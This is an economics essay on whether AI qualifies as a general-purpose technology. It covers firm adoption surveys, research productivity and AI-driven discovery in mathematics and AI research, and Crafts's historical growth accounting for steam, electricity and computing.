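McKinsey's survey gives some evidence of invention by users. In it, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. These decisions were most common in technology and healthcare. The share of organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

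There is less sign that firms have reorganised their work. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help workers with tasks, not to replace them. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that about half of workers who use AI use it for writing and editing, about half use it for search or research, and only 16% use it to automate a process. In a later Gallup survey, described in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users said they now spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate.

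Before generative AI became popular, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used online job adverts to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies (*Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, 2023). They reasoned that many industries would hire people to work with a general-purpose technology, and that some of those jobs would involve research. Machine learning and related data science skills fitted this pattern relatively well. The method can identify a promising technology early, but adverts only show what firms hope to do.

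Demand for AI skills is still concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of job adverts in that sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with an average of 7% across all sectors.

In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), the OECD reviewed the theory and early evidence and concluded that generative AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology and "considerable potential to qualify" as one. It expected much of any future productivity gain to come from the inventions that AI prompts. Baily and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later. Both are broad reviews rather than statistical tests, so they provide better evidence that these inventions exist than of how much they matter.

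Bresnahan was more doubtful about the AI that came before ChatGPT. In *What Innovation Paths for AI to Become a GPT?* (2024), he found that firms had mostly adopted it where they needed to invent little else. An online shop, for example, already records purchases and uses software to choose which products to show each customer, so it can install a better prediction system without changing the rest of the business. If adoption stayed within such firms, AI could be very profitable for them but would have little of the wider effect that economists expect from a general-purpose technology.

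Generative AI has spread well beyond those firms, but Bresnahan's concern still applies to how it is used. Writing is among the most common uses, and workers can draft an email with a chatbot without any further invention. The exposure ratings imply that most of AI's potential lies in tasks that need extra software, which companies have only begun to build. AI therefore meets this criterion only in part. There are many new products, but not yet much evidence of reorganised work. Inventions that scientists and engineers make with AI would also count, and could appear sooner than changes in how whole firms operate.

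### Whether AI is a single technology

Another objection is that the concept doesn't fit AI. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is a "large technical system", more like the internet than a stand-alone invention. They describe an AI system as a combination of algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem to work on. Different companies supply these parts under different rules, and the parts improve at different speeds. Vannuccini and Prytkova accept that AI improves quickly and prompts other inventions, but think it premature, and probably wrong, to call it a general-purpose technology.

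Researchers have used the term "general-purpose technology" freely. Earlier candidates include carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA. None of these has changed the economy as much as electricity did, which is a good reason to be cautious about applying the term to AI.

Part of their case is out of date because they wrote before ChatGPT, when a neural network usually did only the task it was trained for. A system that recognised faces, for example, could not also translate a letter. A single language model can now translate a letter, summarise it and write a program to file it. This brings generative AI closer to having the generic function that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind. It also makes generative AI easier to recognise as a single technology than AI as a whole, which ranges from chess programs to voice recognition.

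AI is part of a larger system, since a language model needs chips, data centres, electricity and data. Electricity was also part of a system, since a motor was useless without power stations and cables. The historian Thomas Hughes developed much of the theory of large technical systems by studying electrical networks. If economists can call electricity a general-purpose technology, being part of a large system should not disqualify AI.

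Thinking of AI as a system still helps predict how quickly it will spread, because progress in one part may achieve little if another part falls behind. Better models will do little for a hospital that cannot legally give them access to patient records, and cheaper chips won't help much in a region without enough electricity for another data centre.

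## AI as a tool for research and invention

When a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, the saving stops growing once all its lawyers use the tool. A laboratory that uses AI to find better battery materials, by contrast, can keep making discoveries, and any number of firms can use each one. Research employs far fewer people than office work, but improving research could do more for long-run growth.

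*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the compound microscope as an example of an invention in the method of invention. How long such a tool can raise growth depends on whether it keeps improving research, which has been getting less productive for most of the past century.

### Why ideas are getting harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

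growth of ideas = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the growth of ideas divided by research effort. Research effort is roughly the number of researchers, and economists usually use growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to measure the growth of ideas. If 1,000 researchers raise TFP by 1% a year, and a decade later the same growth takes 1,400 researchers, research productivity has fallen by 29%.

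Some older growth models treated research productivity as constant, so that a larger research workforce meant permanently faster growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. They found the same pattern in particular fields. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

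One likely reason is that researchers make the easier discoveries first. TFP is an imperfect measure of ideas, since it misses many improvements in health or free online services, but the decline is so large that measurement error probably doesn't explain all of it.

### How much AI would have to add

If research productivity halves every 13 years at today's rate of progress, research effort must double over the same period to keep growth constant. That means increasing research effort by about 5.5% a year.

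Doubling the growth rate is much harder. Research effort would have to double immediately and then keep growing by about 11% a year, because researchers would use up the easier ideas twice as fast and their productivity would halve every six and a half years.

Some of that effort can come from hiring, so the table assumes that the number of human researchers grows by 3% a year and AI supplies the rest. An AI multiplier of 2 means that each researcher achieves as much as two would without further help from AI.

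| Years from now | Effort needed for constant growth | AI multiplier | Effort needed for doubled growth | AI multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1.4 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 26 | 4 | 1.9 | 32 | 14.8 |

If AI doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, and effort otherwise kept growing by its usual 5.5% a year, the boost to growth would fade. TFP growth would double at first, but it would be only a third above its old rate after 13 years and a seventh above it after 26. The total gain would equal 13 years of ordinary progress. At the 2025 US rate of TFP growth, 0.8% a year, TFP would end up about 11% higher than it otherwise would have been. Nearly half of that gain would arrive in the first decade, adding about half a percentage point a year to growth.

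A one-time improvement in research therefore also raises the level of output and not its long-run growth rate, although the increase is large and takes a long time to arrive. To raise growth permanently, AI has to keep making researchers more productive.

Baily and colleagues add that earlier digital tools, including machine learning, are already part of the recent productivity trend, and their effect may be fading. Generative AI would have to match their contribution just to keep productivity growth at its current rate.

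### How researchers use AI

Baily and colleagues describe four ways in which generative AI could make research more efficient. It can improve observation, for example by filling in the blurred parts of a telescope image. It can help with analysis, such as by measuring the attitudes expressed in large collections of text. It can change how research is organised, since a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of a patient or machine, may let a small team study something that once needed a large institution. It can also draft grant applications and literature reviews, although checking the drafts may use up much of the time saved.

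Scientists have taken up these tools quickly. Baily and colleagues cite a study that matched millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to about 3,500 work tasks. People in computing and mathematical jobs used Claude most relative to their numbers, and scientists were close behind. About 60 public companies a quarter now mention AI in connection with research or invention on their conference calls, after a sudden rise in 2023.

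The patent data are harder to interpret. The US Patent and Trademark Office's index of AI-related patents began to rise in 2018 and has stayed 50% above its earlier level since 2019. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. The index also counts inventions in AI itself, so it is weak evidence of whether chemists or engineers are inventing more with AI's help.

Academic papers showed few signs of faster progress by mid-2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers from a large online archive and found that output had grown fastest in AI research. Papers did not seem to contain more results than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

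### Results in mathematics

The clearest evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics, and most of it is more recent than Brand's data. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of those results solved the problem completely and another 27% solved special cases. A computer had fully checked 42% of the results. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

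A model that attempts thousands of problems may solve mostly minor ones, so djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. In one of the recent solutions, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

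AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that, historically, half of notable conjectures remained unsolved after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about two of every 100 problems in three years.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that AI is using up fruitful open problems faster than people can replace them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few are worth solving. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. In terms of the idea production function, a large rise in research effort may be followed by a sharp fall in research productivity, unless AI also gets better at finding questions worth asking.

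### Results in AI research

AI developers also use AI to improve their own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much this had sped up the company's progress. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on a combined index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

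The estimated acceleration depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

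If progress did double, AI must have sped researchers up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Better models come partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their effective labour must rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as progress continues, so Cotra's rough guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

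*TasteVal*, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), directly compares AI with human researchers on eight new AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a model on. A model or a human expert designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that judgement could be measured separately from programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip, and at least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem.

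The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a comparable score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency at reaching good answers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months throughout.

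Jaffe and Sherburn also checked submissions for originality, classing one as "invented" if at least one of its main components did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 model submissions they checked met that standard, and neither did any of the human ones. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is less original than human researchers, but it suggests that both can make a lot of progress without new ideas.

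The test covers only part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, which came with clear scoring rules. When they withheld the scores on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

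### From discoveries to productivity

AI has so far made the most visible progress in fields where results can be checked quickly and cheaply. A mathematician can check a proof by computer, and scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than ten minutes. Most research has no such quick test. A new drug has to go through years of trials. This is a reason not to assume that all research will speed up as much.

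Even in those fields, the results vary. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries up to August. Discoveries of security flaws rose most sharply. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 39 in about seven months, compared with six in all of 2025. METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still improving at its usual pace. However, companies may be keeping some discoveries secret.

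New discoveries are not necessarily useful. In the first half of 2026, the number of published security flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited was only 10% higher. Most of the extra flaws may have been minor, or attackers may not have got to them yet. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results in mathematics, but he expects some uses to follow once people or AI models understand the ideas behind them.

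Drug development is slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months of work. Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results of a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients across four groups and was designed mainly to test safety. More than four years after the company had its candidate, the drug still needed a larger trial.

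Slow steps such as testing and approval can hold back growth by delaying discoveries or by limiting how many get through. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test, approve and start manufacturing. If AI cuts the design stage to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine. If AI also doubles the number of good candidates, twice as many drugs could eventually reach patients each year, but only if hospitals can run twice as many trials. Otherwise, the extra candidates will have to wait. AI could still help by choosing better candidates. If two in ten succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

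Economists and AI researchers disagree about how tightly the slow steps limit everything else. Pessimists treat them as strict bottlenecks. If AI makes half of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. By Anthropic's own figures, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this that their research output had more than doubled (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and readers objected that faster coding adds little if the rest of the work can't keep up.

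Optimists think researchers can replace some slow experiments with more thinking. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour would make research about 3.2 times as productive with no extra experiments. TasteVal gives this view some support, since the best model matched the experts' results with fewer hours of experiments. Models have also become better at predicting how experiments will turn out, and researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can reliably predict its result. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, models had closed half the gap between a simple guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

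The optimistic view is more convincing for software than for medicine. Software companies can test a new product on a computer and release it the same week, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. In biology, a model has much less data for predicting what a drug will do in the human body, and regulators will want trials however good the prediction is. Baily and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether generative AI learns the laws behind what it observes or only a collection of useful shortcuts. Shortcuts may be enough to improve a known method, but they are less likely to work for a new kind of drug or material.

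The effect on national productivity over the next decade therefore depends heavily on how much growth comes from the fast fields. If they supply a third of TFP growth, and AI doubles their output of ideas without affecting the other fields, TFP growth would rise from 0.8% to about 1.1% a year. If they supply half, as Bontadini and colleagues' estimates for software might suggest, it would rise to 1.2%. Either gain would be large for a single technology but well short of a productivity boom, and it would last only if AI kept improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Faster progress in medicine, energy and materials could add more, but much of that gain would probably come after the decade ends.

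## What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Steam, electricity and computers all raised productivity growth, but two of them did so late and by less than is commonly believed. Steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in Britain at its peak. Electricity added about 1 point in the United States in the 1920s, and computing added 1.8 points in the late 1990s. Most of these figures come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who applied roughly the same method to all three technologies. They help test whether general-purpose technologies caused faster growth.

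### How to isolate one technology

Growth accounting can also isolate a single technology. Economists pick out the parts of capital deepening and TFP growth that belong to it. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, adapts a version that two economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, had used for computers:

contribution = (output share of the industry that makes the technology × TFP growth in that industry) + (income share of the capital that embodies it × growth of that capital per hour worked)

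The output share is the industry's sales as a percentage of GDP. The income share is the percentage of national income that the owners of the capital earn from it. The first term grows when a chipmaker produces more computing power with the same staff and machinery, and the second grows when an insurance company gives its staff more or better computers. Where he has the data, Crafts adds a third term for spillovers, which are TFP gains in the industries that use the technology.

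Growth accounting multiplies each input's growth rate by its share of national income, so a technology can improve very quickly and still add little to growth. From 1974 to 1990, the US stock of computer hardware grew by about 29% a year but earned only 1% of national income, so it added about 0.29 points to yearly growth. Ordinary capital with a 30% share of income would have added about as much by growing 1% a year.

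### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added little to British productivity growth before 1800. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) shows that steam horsepower per worker rose by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. But income from steam engines was only about 0.1% of national income, so the added horsepower contributed about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (4.3% × 0.001). Cheaper steam power contributed another 0.005 points. The total, about 0.01 points a year, would raise output per worker by 0.4% over 40 years.

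Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew only a little faster, at 5.2% a year, but the engines' share of income had risen to 1.2%. The same calculation therefore gives about 0.06 percentage points a year, roughly fifteen times the earlier figure, almost entirely because of the larger share.

Crafts estimates the gain from cheaper steam power by calculating how much it saved Britain. A steam horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1907, the nearest year with data, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

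Britain had 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830, when water wheels still supplied as much. By 1870 it had about 2.06 million, of which about 1.67 million was in use. Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. High-pressure engines cut this to about 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and later designs cut it to 2. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used nearly half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

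In 1850–70, steam added more to British productivity growth through transport than through factory engines. Stationary engines contributed 0.12 percentage points a year, railways 0.26 and steamships 0.03. The total of 0.41 points was steam's peak contribution, and it came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Crafts's 2001 study put steam's total contribution in 1830–60 at 0.26 points a year, almost a quarter of the growth in British GDP per person. The later study, which produced the 1850–70 figures, divides the period differently and finds 0.20 points for 1830–50.

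These figures leave out spillovers, so they could be too low. Historians have found little sign of spillovers before 1850. The main textile machines of the eighteenth century were designed for other sources of power, and canals had already determined where most industry would be. Crafts also made a deliberately generous estimate. Cotton textiles had TFP growth of around 2% a year in 1830–60 and sales worth about 10% of GDP, so attributing all of that growth to steam would add only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy. Spillovers may have been larger later in the nineteenth century, when better engines made it easier to run big factories in cities.

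### Electricity

The evidence for electricity comes mainly from one decade. TFP in US manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to a new kind of factory based on electric power.

David and Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth tended to accelerate most in those that went furthest in giving each machine its own electric motor. From that relationship, they attribute 2.4 points a year of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s to the motors, half of the 4.8-point acceleration. Manufacturing made up about 30% of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points a year to national TFP growth. Crafts includes this spillover in estimating electricity's total contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 points a year, and without it the total would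 have been only about 0.3.

Most of electricity's measured effect depends on a comparison between industries, which can mislead. A manager modernising a factory might have bought new motors, hired better engineers and closed the oldest workshops in the same year. The measured effect of the motors would then include the gains from all three changes.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, revised the underlying data with new estimates for 38 US industries between 1899 and 1941. They found that TFP grew more slowly than the older figures suggested, and that the growth was spread broadly across industries. In an earlier version of the study, Bakker and colleagues tested and rejected the claim that four "great inventions", including electricity, caused most of it. The 5.3% figure comes from the older data, so it is probably too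 high.

ITIF (2018) cites an estimate that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30% of US productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. It considers this too low because the economists could study only some of the industries that benefited. Even if the true figure were 50%, half of the growth would have come from other sources.

The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks that America's willingness to let new firms and methods drive out old ones, or "creative destruction", may explain the growth of the 1920s better than electrification or the car does. The two explanations are compatible, since factories would have electrified faster in a country that let outdated competitors fail. If Langlois is even partly right, the same technology could add much less to growth in a country that protects its existing firms.

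### Computers

Computing has the best data and the largest measured effect. Oliner and Sichel estimate that semiconductors, computers, software and communications equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, half of the total. These technologies were already adding more than steam ever had, though many economists of the time were disappointed with computers.

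Computing's contribution to growth more than doubled in the late 1990s because its growth rates and its share of income both rose. Between 1996 and 2000, the stock of computer hardware grew by 36% a year and total factor productivity in semiconductor manufacturing by 49%. Computing capital's share of income rose from 3.3% in 1974–90 to 6.3% in 1996–2001.

The US experience with computers in the 1990s is the strongest historical evidence that a general-purpose technology can raise national growth. US labour productivity growth rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. Computing's contribution rose by about the same amount, from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration.

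Computing's contribution to growth fell from 1.84 percentage points a year in 1995–2000 to 1.12 in 2000–06, according to *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (Crafts, 2010), which uses later estimates by Oliner, Sichel and Kevin Stiroh. Two-thirds of the drop came from slower capital deepening, because firms were adding computers and software less quickly. Growth in the whole economy slowed sharply after 2004. By 2012–17, US labour productivity was growing by only 0.8% a year, according to Bontadini and colleagues.

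### Comparing the three

The table below shows Crafts's estimates. Those for steam and computing come from his 2010 study, and those for electricity come from his 2001 study. The electricity figures refer to total output rather than output per hour, so they are slightly larger than per-hour figures would be.

| Technology | Period | Points from added capital | Points from TFP in producing it | Points from spillovers | Total (points a year) |
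|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | not measured | 0.01 |
| | 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | not measured | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | not measured | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | not measured | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | not measured | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Computing, US | 1973–95 | 0.46 | 0.28 | not measured | 0.74 |
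| | 1995–2000 | 1.09 | 0.75 | not measured | 1.84 |
| | 2000–06 | 0.61 | 0.51 | not measured | 1.12 |

On these estimates, none of the three technologies produced a productivity boom by itself. A boom requires growth to rise by about one percentage point for around a decade, so a technology's contribution would have to rise by that much to produce one alone. Steam's contribution rose by at most 0.4 points. Electricity's rose by about 0.6 points, from roughly 0.35 in 1899–1919 to 0.98 in the 1920s. Computing's rose by 1.1 points, but only for five years. Its average over 1995–2006 was about 0.7 points higher than in 1973–95.

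Computing might have caused a boom by itself if its unmeasured spillovers were large enough. Otherwise, the faster growth of the 1920s and the years around 2000 must have had other causes as well. For AI to bring about a boom, it would have to add more to growth than steam, electricity or computers measurably did, or arrive while something else was also raising growth.

Supporters of the case for AI can point out that each technology in the table added more to growth than the one before, and did so sooner. Crafts suggests that societies are getting better at exploiting new technologies, perhaps because of more education, better science, stronger capital markets and more public support for research. The technologies themselves also differed in how quickly they became cheaper. The cost of steam power fell by about seven-eighths between 1760 and 1910. The cost of computing fell by around half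 every year from 1950 to 2005, so it fell by seven-eighths about every three years.

Bontadini and colleagues add that AI starts from a much larger base. Software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam reached only in the 1860s. Growth accounting weights a technology's contribution by its share of the economy, so AI could have a large effect sooner than steam did. They project that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe.

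This is a good reason to expect AI to show up in the statistics sooner than steam did. But the 4% covers all software, so AI's own share is smaller. A large base also grows more slowly in percentage terms for a given amount of investment, as Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge. Their projection depends on how much AI continues to improve the production of software and other knowledge, which cannot be inferred from the size of the industry.

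### Why growth was often slower in these eras

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the economy slowed in both the electricity and computing eras, and that the slowdown was worse in the computing era. But a technology can add a good deal to growth while the economy as a whole slows down, so these slowdowns do not by themselves show that electricity and computers added little.

Their finding doesn't contradict the growth accounting. US labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, and computing supplied half of that, so all other sources together added less than 0.7 points. Those sources had weakened by more than computing added. AI could likewise add 0.7 points a year while national productivity growth stayed flat or fell.

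Economists disagree about whether computers helped to cause the slowdown. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite one study that attributes much of it to the cost of learning to use the new technology, and another that reaches the opposite conclusion. They date the computing era from 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor, but by their account growth had already been falling for more than a decade, so the microprocessor can't have started the decline.

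The slowdown at the start of the electricity era is less certain. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and recovered after about 1915. But in the long-run figures in Crafts's 2010 study, US labour productivity growth rose from 1.1% a year in 1855–90 to 1.9% in 1890–1905 and 2.0% in 1905–27. The periods don't match exactly, and Crafts's first period includes the Civil War, but it is hard to see an early slump followed by a boom in these figures.

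The fastest growth in those figures, 3.1% a year, came in 1948–66, between the two eras. It may have been a late effect of electricity and the car, but if a technology's effects can arrive at any time over 70 years, almost any period of fast growth will fit the theory.

Jovanovic and Rousseau used the historical pattern to make a forecast, which is a better test. Because computing was still spreading and getting cheaper in the early 2000s, they expected growth to be higher in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Halfway through that period, the forecast looks wrong. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that growth has not averaged more than 2.7% a year in any business cycle since 2000, compared with 3.1% in 1948–66. Robert Gordon, an economist who doubted that computers would match electricity, has so far been closer to the truth. AI may still raise growth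 enough to make the forecast correct, but the analogy with electricity was little help in predicting the weak growth of the 2010s.

### How far to trust the estimates

Crafts's figures show how much each technology contributed to growth, but not how much faster the economy grew because of it. Crafts (2003), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*, says the latter is much harder to determine. Without the railway, British investors would have put some of their money into canals, ships or factories and earned a return there.

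Robert Fogel, who studied American railways in the 1960s, measured their contribution to the economy by counting only the cost savings. He compared the price of sending freight by rail with the price of sending it by water, and multiplied the difference by the amount railways carried. The saving came to no more than 4.7% of US national income in 1890. Fogel concluded that no single innovation was vital to the country's growth in the nineteenth century.

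Applying Fogel's approach to the table means ignoring the points from added capital. Steam's peak contribution then falls from 0.41 to 0.21 points a year, and computing's from 1.84 to 0.75. Electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls only from 0.98 to about 0.75, because most of its effect came from spillovers. Crafts thinks many economists would place the truth somewhere between the two sets of figures. The issue matters just as much for AI, because the companies building data centres could have invested the money in something else.

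Spillovers are the least certain part of the estimates. The figure for electricity comes from a single comparison, and there is no figure for steam or computing. In 2001, computing's spillovers looked as if they might be large. TFP growth outside the computing industry had risen from 0.51% a year in 1974–95 to 1.13% in 1996–2000, and Crafts suspected that firms were reorganising their work around computers. Oliner and Sichel's next set of figures, which used revised data and added the recession year of 2001, put the later growth rate at only 0.47%, hardly more than before 1995. Early signs of AI's spillovers in national statistics could also mostly disappear when the figures are updated.

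The way prices are measured also makes computing's contribution look larger. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so if this year's $1,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's, they treat the price as having halved. Nobody has made a similar index for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated the effect by comparing US figures with those from Britain, which did not adjust prices in the same way. In 1979–89, US figures showed computer prices falling 7.3 percentage points a year faster than British ones. He estimates that the adjustment adds almost 0.2 percentage points to computing's yearly contribution to growth. Without it, computing before 1995 would have added about as much as electricity did in 1899–1929, but still far more than steam.

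A more basic problem is that economists chose these three technologies because they succeeded. Suppose twelve technologies in the past two centuries looked as promising early on as AI does now, and three of them raised national growth. A study of those three would find that all of them worked, even though the full record would suggest odds of one in four. Nobody knows the real number of candidates, partly because people soon forget the disappointments.

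The 1920s and the late 1990s are also singled out because growth was fast then, so a forecaster who treats them as typical of a general-purpose technology will expect too much. Electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth over three decades, compared with 0.98 in the 1920s, and computing added less than 1 point a year for most of the time since 1973.

Studying only successful technologies is less of a problem for conclusions about how those technologies worked. Steam, electricity and computing all added little to growth while their shares of the economy were small, which follows from arithmetic rather than from the choice of cases. If AI belongs with them, their record is a reasonable guide to the size of the gain. It is a much weaker guide to whether AI belongs with them, which depends on evidence about AI itself.

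## Why the gains from new technologies arrive late

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. Economists called this the Solow paradox, and it soon got worse. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US labour productivity grew by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1% from 1950 to 1972.

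Paul David, an economic historian, sorted the explanations into three groups. Statisticians might be missing the gains, for example by not counting an airline's new 24-hour booking service as extra output. Enthusiasts might have exaggerated what computers could do. Or computers might be as useful as their supporters believed, but only once firms had changed the way they worked. David had argued since 1989 that firms needed time to adjust. His main evidence was how long American factories took to benefit from the dynamo, which generates electricity.

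### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines through shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the factory stopped if the engine broke down.

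Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For the next ten years or so, most adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but it did not change how people worked inside the building.

In the early 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and they could put related machines in the same room. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. It remained a major form of electric drive until the end of the First World War.

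Putting a motor on each machine, known as "unit drive", also took about 25 years to catch on. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the war. Without the shafts, firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when a product changed, lift heavy parts with overhead cranes and build factories with lighter roofs. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's 1990 article, also describes how manufacturers could now spread production across a single storey. Single-storey plants spread mainly as firms put up new buildings, because few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

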